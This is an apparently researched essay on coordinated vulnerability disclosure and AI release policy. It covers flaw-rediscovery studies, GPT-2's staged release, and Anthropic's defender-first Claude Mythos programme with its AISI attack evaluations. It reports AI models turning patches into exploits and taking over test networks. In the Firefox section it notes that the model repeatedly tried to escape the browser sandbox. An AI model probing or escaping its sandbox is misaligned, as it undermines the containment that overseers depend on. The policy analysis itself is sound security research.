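In 2014, researchers at Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, within days of each other. The flaw had been there for years. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often separate researchers find the same flaw.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report from the research organisation RAND, used a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits, gathered between 2002 and 2016, to check how many of the underlying flaws other people had since made public. The median share made public was 0.87% within 90 days, 5.76% within a year and 40% over the whole 14 years. On average, an exploit remained useful for 6.9 years after someone first found the flaw.

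*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 mostly serious flaws that people had reported to vendors and counted how many had at least two independent finders. The overall rate was 12.7%. It was 10.8% for the Chrome browser (195 of 1,798), 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system (77 of 352). For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report. However, the count seldom includes discoveries made after a patch became public. The first version of the paper had higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically.

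The two studies measured different things. People who report flaws to vendors often examine the same products with similar tools, so they should find more of the same flaws as each other than as a private group that builds exploits. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private and public researchers look for different flaws. Neither study directly measured how likely an attacker is to have the flaw that a defender has just reported, which is what someone setting a deadline needs to know.

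In Rescorla's formula, a p of 12.7% would justify disclosure only if secret attacks did about seven times as much harm as public ones. But a flaw can survive for many years, so the 40% figure may be more relevant. At 40%, secret attacks would have to do only one and a half times as much harm as public ones.

### The DNS flaw of 2008

Keeping a flaw secret becomes much harder once a patch exists. In early 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts website names into the numerical addresses computers use. An attacker could use the flaw to send people to a false website. The flaw was in the system's design, so it affected many vendors' products.

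Engineers from several vendors met at Microsoft on 31 March to plan a joint response. They released coordinated patches on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he presented the details at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August. This schedule would have given DNS server operators 29 days to install the patches.

The engineers had chosen a general fix that made forged answers harder to pass off as real, partly because it revealed less about the flaw. On 21 July the researcher Thomas Dullien published a good guess at what the flaw was. The security firm Matasano, which already knew the details, then posted an explanation. It soon removed the post, but copies had spread, and exploit code was public within days. Operators had 13 days to install the fix before the details came out, instead of the planned 29.

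The flaw stayed secret for more than three months before the patches came out. Few people knew about it, and all of them wanted to protect the same system. After 8 July, every expert knew that a serious flaw existed and roughly where to look.

Project Zero later decided that a vaguer announcement would be safe. In July 2025, it began a trial of naming the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). The team hoped this would help companies that build on other people's software prepare for the fix. It reasoned that the announcement hardly helps an attacker, because all complex software has flaws. That argument is less convincing now that searching a whole product no longer takes an expert weeks.

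### AI and the patch gap

Firefox is a favourable case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically and users only have to restart it. But its developer, Mozilla, adds fixes to the browser's public source code before releasing them to users. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 Firefox security patches. Users waited a median of 19 days for the release, and then still had to restart the browser.

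Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave several of its models each patch without Mozilla's explanation of the flaw and turned off the models' safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview located and triggered the flaw in 14 of the 18 cases and built working exploits for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour and was ready 18 days before the release of the corrected version of Firefox. All eight took about 12 hours.

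These exploits worked against the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, which the researchers tested separately from the full browser. A real attacker would also have to find victims and avoid detection, among other things. Anthropic's publicly available models were much worse at building exploits. Claude Opus 4.8 could trigger 11 of the flaws but built only two exploits. The older Opus 4.5 could trigger two of the flaws.

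Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, which makes its patches harder to interpret. Mythos Preview still triggered 18 of 21 Windows flaws and built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The exploits cost about $2,000 each on average. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those. Xiao and colleagues think the ratings reflect what human researchers can do.

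For comparison, in a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more after disclosure to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. Even Microsoft's managed update service typically needs seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the devices in a fleet, and forces a restart only on day 11. Hospitals and factories often have equipment that they can update only during planned maintenance, or only when the manufacturer allows it.

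Mozilla now releases small Firefox updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. This shortens users' wait, but a week is still much longer than an hour. Xiao and colleagues consider preventing flaws a more durable solution, for example by rewriting critical components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors.

### Shorter deadlines

According to Landolt and colleagues, coordinated disclosure works under three conditions, all of which AI has weakened. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the vendor must patch it before anyone else finds it, and users must be able to install the patch faster than attackers can reverse-engineer it.

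The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes two examples of faster discovery from the spring of 2026. In the first, the security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a serious flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had already reported it within six weeks. In the second, a researcher who had found a flaw in Linux agreed with its distributors to keep it secret for five days. It stayed secret for only hours because other people had independently found and published the same class of flaw. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft saw attacks within 24 hours. A related Linux flaw had become public a week earlier, so others may have known where to look. These cases don't provide a rate to compare with the rates from 2017, but Anthropic also says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve.

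In November 2026 both Google and Anthropic shortened their disclosure deadlines. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero ended the 30 days it had allowed for users to install a patch. It now considers immediate exploitation after a patch "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", so it sees little point in withholding the details for another month. Anthropic's new policy, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, applies to flaws its models find in other people's software.

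The table gives the number of days from report to publication of the full details, leaving aside exceptions such as flaws already under attack.

| Policy | Patch on day 20 | Patch on day 80 | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 50 | 110 | 90 |
| Project Zero, from November 2026 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
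| Anthropic, serious flaws reported from 1 January 2027 | 50 | 30 | 30 |

For now, Project Zero keeps a flaw secret for longer than before if the vendor patches it quickly. From 2028, if a vendor releases a patch on day 20, its users will have only ten days to install it before publication.

Anthropic will allow 45 days for less serious flaws, while Project Zero ignores severity when setting deadlines because it doesn't change how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Rescorla's formula supports Project Zero on this point, because a more severe flaw raises the harm from private exploitation (C_priv) and public exploitation (C_pub) together, which leaves the comparison unchanged. But different deadlines help a small team with dozens of reports decide which flaws to fix first.

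Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change to its deadline would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also warned that some vendors would stop trying to meet the deadline, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Ivan Milenkovic, a security executive at Qualys, called this a fair objection but said the alternative was "letting attackers set the deadline". In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will eventually burn out and give up. ITPro also reports that the firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws discovered in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. By contrast, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) left deadlines open by default because the company expected its models to find more complex flaws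 that take longer to fix.

In the model by Arora and colleagues, shorter deadlines are better if attackers rediscover flaws sooner and AI makes patches cheaper to write. Attackers do seem to be rediscovering flaws sooner. It is less certain that patches are getting cheaper, because the large firms in Mosk's data still took about 110 days to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative after they received Mythos. That is just inside the Initiative's 120-day limit, so some firms may have been working to the deadline. A 30-day limit would speed up those firms, but it would expose customers to attack if their firm needed the extra time.

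### From flaws to models

A laboratory that gives defenders early access to a model can also set a deadline, because a known release date gives them a reason to hurry. Commey prefers to end the defender-first window when defenders reach certain milestones, but slow defenders could then delay the release, which would weaken the pressure on them. Combining milestones with a latest possible release date would keep some of that pressure. It would still be less direct than in software disclosure, where one vendor can usually write the fix, because thousands of organisations would each have to act on a model's release themselves.

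Project Zero's experience also suggests caution about giving selected defenders early access. By default, the team refuses to share unpublished reports with other affected organisations, because such sharing has led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Leaks matter less with a hosted model because the provider can close an account, but the provider still has to choose whom to let in.

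More frequent rediscovery may make a defender-first window more useful. If a model tends to lead everyone to the same flaws, defenders who use it first can remove the ones attackers would have found. If flaws are so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one, defenders can fix hundreds without much hindering an attacker who later gets the same model. In a related result for software updates, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a later game model, finds that disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when attackers can search for new ones with little effort.

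Publishing a model's weights differs from publishing a flaw mainly because no patch makes the model less useful to attackers. A flaw's description becomes less useful with every machine that installs the vendor's fix. People can use a published model to search for flaws in programs written after its release, and to reconstruct flaws from new security patches before users have installed them.

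## GPT-2: the staged release of 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce disinformation. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term borrowed from software security. Over the next nine months it released GPT-2 in four sizes, the first prominent staged release of a language model.

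### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. Given an opening, the model continued in a matching style. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. About half the samples were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, but the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that people would use the model for misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts, and spam. It published a technical paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code, and the training data.

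OpenAI did not promise in its announcement to release the rest later. It wrote that it was not sure the decision was right and would discuss it again in six months. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give others time to discuss the consequences. It did not adopt a staged release until May, when it also began sharing the two largest versions privately with research partners.

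| Release in 2019 | Number of weights | Share of full model | Published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | Technical paper |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the release, model-sharing agreement |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | Program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI first listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later revised those figures. It released the full model's weights 264 days after the announcement.

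OpenAI's reasons for staging the release changed. In May it judged the second version much less risky than the full one and thought many groups could already train something similar. By November other developers had released larger language models, so holding back the last version offered little protection. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

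### What the partners found

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. In a later Cornell survey, readers gave the three larger versions of GPT-2 credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10.

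In November, OpenAI treated the small increase in score over the previous version, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model. Comparing each model only with the one before it has a weakness, because every release raises the baseline for the next. The score rose by 0.84 points from the second version to the full model, more than four times the increase OpenAI considered.

The Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and showed that the resulting models could produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but found no strong evidence that anyone had used it that way. It acknowledged that it could not see every threat.

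Detection went less well. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Suppose a website checks a million posts, of which 10,000 are synthetic, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 synthetic posts but also flags 49,500 that people wrote. With 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. The gap in accuracy remained after nine months of work, and OpenAI expected detection to get harder as models grew.

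### The students' copies

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) estimated the cost of copying it in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight graphics chips a month to train, and GPT-2 was about ten times larger. Renting 80 such chips for a month would cost around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected the first successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

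Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was among the first to try to replicate GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he reports spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and says Google lent him the expensive chips for free. In June he said he would publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

He then changed his mind. In an *Addendum*, he also reported that his copy was much weaker than the original, although he had used at least as much hardware. On a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better, his copy scored 43.8 and OpenAI's model 18.7 on one text collection, and 109.5 and 8.6 on another. He doubted that his copy wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download. He still withheld it, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model,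 and partly as a gesture of cooperation.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better. They had no experience with language models but adapted the code of Grover, a model another team had built to write and detect fake news. Their write-up with colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the collections they tried. They published the weights in late August, days after OpenAI noted that nobody had released a model of that size.

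A comparable model became public a little over six months into the delay. OpenAI withheld its own model for about ten more weeks, while people could download the comparable one elsewhere.

The staged release might have ended sooner if others had been less patient. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face decided not to release the large model, Grover's developers at first held back their largest versions, and the start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own text generator. This restraint was voluntary, and one group that disagreed was enough to end it, as with the neutron results in 1939.

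### From $43,000 to $73

The engineer Andrej Karpathy has since trained GPT-2-level models several times. He estimates that OpenAI's original training run cost about $43,000, based on 32 of Google's AI chips running for a week at $8 an hour each. In July 2024, he reproduced GPT-2 in 24 hours for $672, using a single machine with eight newer chips (Morales, *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*). In January 2026, he reported beating GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training, for about $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026).

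That is a 600-fold fall in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, a little slower than the estimates for AI in general. The figures are rental prices for one successful run and leave out failed attempts and people's time. It is also less certain that the 2024 figure is for a model as capable as GPT-2, because Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024) notes that the evaluations were not comprehensive.

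If the price of training fell 2.5-fold a year, it would only have halved during the 264 days of OpenAI's staged release. Cheaper training therefore explains little of how quickly the copies appeared. Free chips and borrowed code mattered more, and an estimate of what a copy should cost includes neither.

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

Many academic researchers disliked the decision. They saw GPT-2 as a larger version of a model OpenAI had already published, and some suspected the company of withholding it to attract headlines. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) reports that OpenAI gave selected news outlets a demonstration of the model it was keeping from researchers, and that one AI publication wrote an open letter asking for its release.

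Other critics argued that the delay hurt defenders. Howard expected the most serious misuse to come from a foreign government, which could easily spend $100,000 to reproduce the model, while small organisations that wanted to study or counter machine-generated text could not afford to. But he liked having a few months to prepare, and he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, at first argued that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

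Some people who doubted the delay still thought it was a good, low-stakes way for OpenAI to practice for a model that might really be dangerous. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who said in 2019 that the staged release was not very useful because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set "a precedent for future projects".

The argument restarted in 2025, when OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected human-level AI to arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and later left the company, denied that this expectation played any part. He wrote on X that OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, and that many security experts had thanked it. According to Nolan, Brundage feared that the new account would lead people to demand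 overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before a company held anything back. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz worries that people will conclude that OpenAI "looked silly" without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake.

It is hard to tell whether OpenAI withheld the full model for publicity, since a sincere warning and a stunt would have produced the same headlines. OpenAI's later conduct counts somewhat in its favour, because it paid attention to outside findings, published results that made its own detector look inadequate, and eventually released the weights.

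### Who gains when AI research is published

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) noticed that both sides of this dispute had borrowed their arguments from software security. Gokaslan, for instance, told them that researchers often keep a software flaw secret for only about a month, so several months was too long for GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether the comparison holds.

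On the attackers' side, they consider whether an attacker would get the knowledge anyway and whether the attacker could use it. Publication most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have produced it themselves. The zone depends on what a laboratory publishes. A paper with a new idea helps experts, while weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

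OpenAI published the paper but withheld the weights. This delayed people who could run GPT-2 but could not raise $50,000 or borrow the chips to train a copy, a group that probably included most spammers. It did little to stop the foreign government that Howard had in mind. Shevlane and Dafoe answer this kind of objection by arguing that one should count all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable. Commey makes a similar point by treating sophisticated and opportunistic adversaries separately.

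Publication helps defenders if it leads more people to look for a solution, if an effective one exists, and if that solution is easy to distribute. Software flaws tend to meet these conditions, since a patch usually removes the flaw completely and many programs install patches automatically. AI that imitates people exploits habits that are much harder to change. For example, staff recognise people by their voices, and a company could not remove that habit and would not want to. In one case from 2019, criminals exploited it by using a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone.

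Detectors are only a partial answer. Grover's developers found that discarding every article their detector caught left articles that were harder to detect. The large platforms that would run such detectors also employ AI researchers who could build the models themselves, so they gain less from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They consider only effects on security, not the other benefits of open science.

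Their argument also implies that a delay achieves less when no good defence exists, because defenders have less to do with the extra months, as the detection results for GPT-2 suggest. A model that finds software flaws is a better candidate for a delay, because vendors can patch the flaws it finds.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common defence of publication, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They argue that researchers should instead ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. The Brown students relied on the argument that others could easily copy GPT-2, while Leahy decided not to act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe's question makes sense as an ethical rule, but a laboratory that wants to know how long its delay will last still has to predict what others will do.

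### A delay with little to protect against

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 to the public in November 2019, and the wave of automated disinformation it had feared did not visibly follow. If the delay had been preventing serious harm, some of that harm should have appeared after the release. More likely, GPT-2 was too weak to be much use to propagandists, although covert use is hard to detect and better models soon replaced it. The case is therefore poor evidence on whether delaying a release protects anyone, though it does help show whether a laboratory can organise a delay.

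The results on that narrower question were fairly good. OpenAI got four research organisations to study models before release and wrote a legal agreement that other developers could reuse. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the partnerships worth repeating.

But OpenAI chose its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, suggests that a neutral third party should decide who gets early access, since auditors may otherwise fear losing theirs if they publish unflattering results. A staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked them after 12 days.

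Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, has reconsidered the episode. His *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) describes the company's claims at the time as "very confident". *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his comparison of forecasting to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. Clark has also become wary of proposals to license AI developers, but still thinks governments should measure what AI systems can do and how they spread. Better measurement would help with the timing, since other developers may lose patience if a laboratory withholds a model before there is anything to defend against.

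Few developers copied the staged release. According to The Decoder, the industry instead tested its models, added safeguards and then released them. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, only as a hosted model.

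## Claude Mythos Preview: a model given to defenders first

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. The model's ability to find and exploit software flaws made it dangerous, but also useful to defenders. When OpenAI held back GPT-2, defenders had little use for the extra months.

### The announcement of 7 April

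Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a misconfigured publishing system exposed a blog post warning that models like Mythos would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April, together with an early-access programme called Project Glasswing.

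Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

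Most of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic could not describe them. For many, it instead published a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details of the finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check that they match it.

The 11 launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits are valued at Anthropic's own prices ($25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens), so the programme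 may have cost the company less than $100 million.

Anthropic expected other developers, some of them possibly less careful, to have similar models before long. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous answers. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it wanted to release later models of the same class after testing better safeguards on a less capable one. The defender-first window therefore had no end date. Its length depended on Anthropic's progress with safeguards, whereas Commey's proposed milestones would measure how much the defenders had fixed.

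### The UK tests

AISI independently tested the model on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each exercise tests an isolated skill, so AISI also built simulated networks on which an attack takes many steps. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving at that limit. Mythos failed to complete the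 attack on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems.

AISI later received a newer version of the model, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, chance alone could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Glasswing members received this newer version. The first published results came from an earlier internal version, so they probably understated the capabilities of the model members had.

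These were easy targets in some ways. The model started with network access, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Firefox

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows what a well-prepared defender could do with early access. In April, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 flaws it had found with Mythos. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. An attacker could exploit a high-severity flaw during normal use, such as when someone visits a web page.

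In all, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them. Besides the 271, Mozilla found another 111 itself, about a third with Mythos, a third with other models and a third with older methods such as fuzzing. Mozilla therefore used Mythos to find nearly three-quarters of the flaws it fixed that month.

Part of this result came from a system Mozilla had built earlier in the year around Claude Opus 4.6. It ran many searches in parallel, each on a particular file. The model had to back up every suspected flaw with a test that triggered it, which weeded out false alarms. With this system in place, switching to Mythos was trivial. Monthly fixes had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March. More than 100 people also contributed code to the effort.

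Anthropic says Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos for Firefox 150 as it had with Opus 4.6 for Firefox 148. Mozilla credits both better models and its own improved methods, so the increase can't be attributed to the change of model alone.

Firefox runs websites inside a sandbox, a restricted environment, so an attacker usually can't take over a computer with just one of the 271 flaws and has to combine several. Mozilla treats certain kinds of crash as dangerous and spends its time fixing them rather than building exploits to find out which flaws an attacker could use. In the logs, the model also repeatedly tried to escape the sandbox by a route that Mozilla had already closed by changing the browser's design.

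The security expert Bruce Schneier concluded in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favours defenders if they can patch their software and get the patches to users quickly. Mozilla comes closer to this than most because it has paid engineers who know the code, and Firefox downloads its own updates.

### From findings to patches

The initial update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The update gives no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had confirmed or fixed. In Mosk's data, the large firms in the programme fixed reported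 flaws no faster than before.

More is public about a separate project, in which Anthropic itself scanned over 1,000 open-source programs. As of May, about 6,200 of the project's candidate findings were serious by the model's own estimate. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) also recorded in May.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
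|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated serious) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Installed by users | Not measured | Not measured |

The November figures include findings by other Claude models, so they overstate what Mythos did. Some of the reported flaws are also not among the confirmed ones, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

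By November, human reviewers had confirmed 94% of the findings they checked. But the share of reported flaws with a patch rose only from 6% to 12% in more than five months. Over that time, Anthropic sent about 3,500 more reports and maintainers released about 530 more patches, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Some of those reports may be wrong or unimportant, and Anthropic acknowledges that it misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

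Human work limits how quickly flaws get fixed. Six outside security firms reproduce the findings and write reports, and then the maintainers, often volunteers, have to design a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In May the company said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excludes flaws that were still unpatched. Companies that scanned their own code with a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to these companies not having to go through anyone else.

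In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, independently checked Anthropic's numbers. In late summer, Garrity found 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, while its dashboard showed 421. Claude's severity ratings were also too high. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with the maintainers' 51.3%. In 18 cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it, which suggests that a backlog of unreported flaws loses value as others find them. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company lowered three of its totals in November, mainly because many of the reported flaws were duplicates.

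Few attackers seem to have used these flaws. In July, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 126 published flaws from Anthropic's findings and evidence of attacks on only one, in the publishing system Ghost. Among 1,061 flaws found with the help of any AI tool, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the usual rate. These figures don't show how many attacks the programme prevented, because nobody knows which flaws attackers would have found and used if Anthropic had stayed silent. The counts may also rise, since attacks often start months after a flaw becomes public.

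### Who was left out

The first members were mostly large technology companies. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware were not well represented. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in those industries. It estimated that a major attack on most of the new members could affect more than 100 million people.

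Choosing members this way protects many people with few members. A hospital that runs Linux benefits from a Linux patch even if it has never heard of Mythos. But nobody in the programme was looking for flaws in software that only the hospital uses, and most countries had no member. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, but many instead encountered Mythos through a stream of reports about their code.

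Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. If the number is 200,000, the expanded programme reached about one in a thousand of them. Anthropic was also not entirely free to expand the programme further. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) cites a report that the White House had urged the company not to broaden access, because of national security concerns.

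Each new member is also another way in for outsiders. An outside group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview through a vendor.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier objects that decisions about releasing such models are too important for one company to make. He expects regulation eventually and asks for more openness in the meantime. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might one day take over this kind of work. The Stanford report on foundation models had earlier proposed a similar body to decide who gets early access.

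### Finding the same flaws with cheaper models

Withholding Mythos would achieve little if models that anyone can use were just as good. Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which sells a rival AI system for finding flaws, tested this with Anthropic's showcase examples. One was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that let an outsider take complete control of certain servers. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight cheaper models he tested spotted it. The smallest, an open-weight model, cost $0.11 per million tokens.

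But Fort had given the models the faulty function and explained how an attacker's data could reach it, whereas Mythos had to find the function in a huge amount of code. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection and adds that the models received hints about what kind of flaw to look for.

After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported the flaw in the corrected code. Fort then gave six models the corrected function three times each. Only one recognised it as safe every time, and three never did. On the harder OpenBSD example, only one of eight models worked out the whole flaw. Fort concludes that a good system around the model matters more than the model itself, partly because such a system can catch these errors.

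The FreeBSD example also required an exploit. The flaw gave an attacker room for about 300 bytes, but Mythos's attack needed over 1,000, so Mythos split it across 15 separate messages. When Fort described the problem to the cheaper models, none proposed this. Several suggested other solutions, which he did not test.

Fort answered the main objection with a second experiment, described in *System Over Model*. He used a simple program to pass every file in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, to a cheap model without telling it where to look. The kernel has about 35,000 files, and the run produced hundreds of findings. His team examined the 30 to 40 that looked most promising and found several real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. All the experiments together cost less than $100 in model use, not counting the time people spent on the review.

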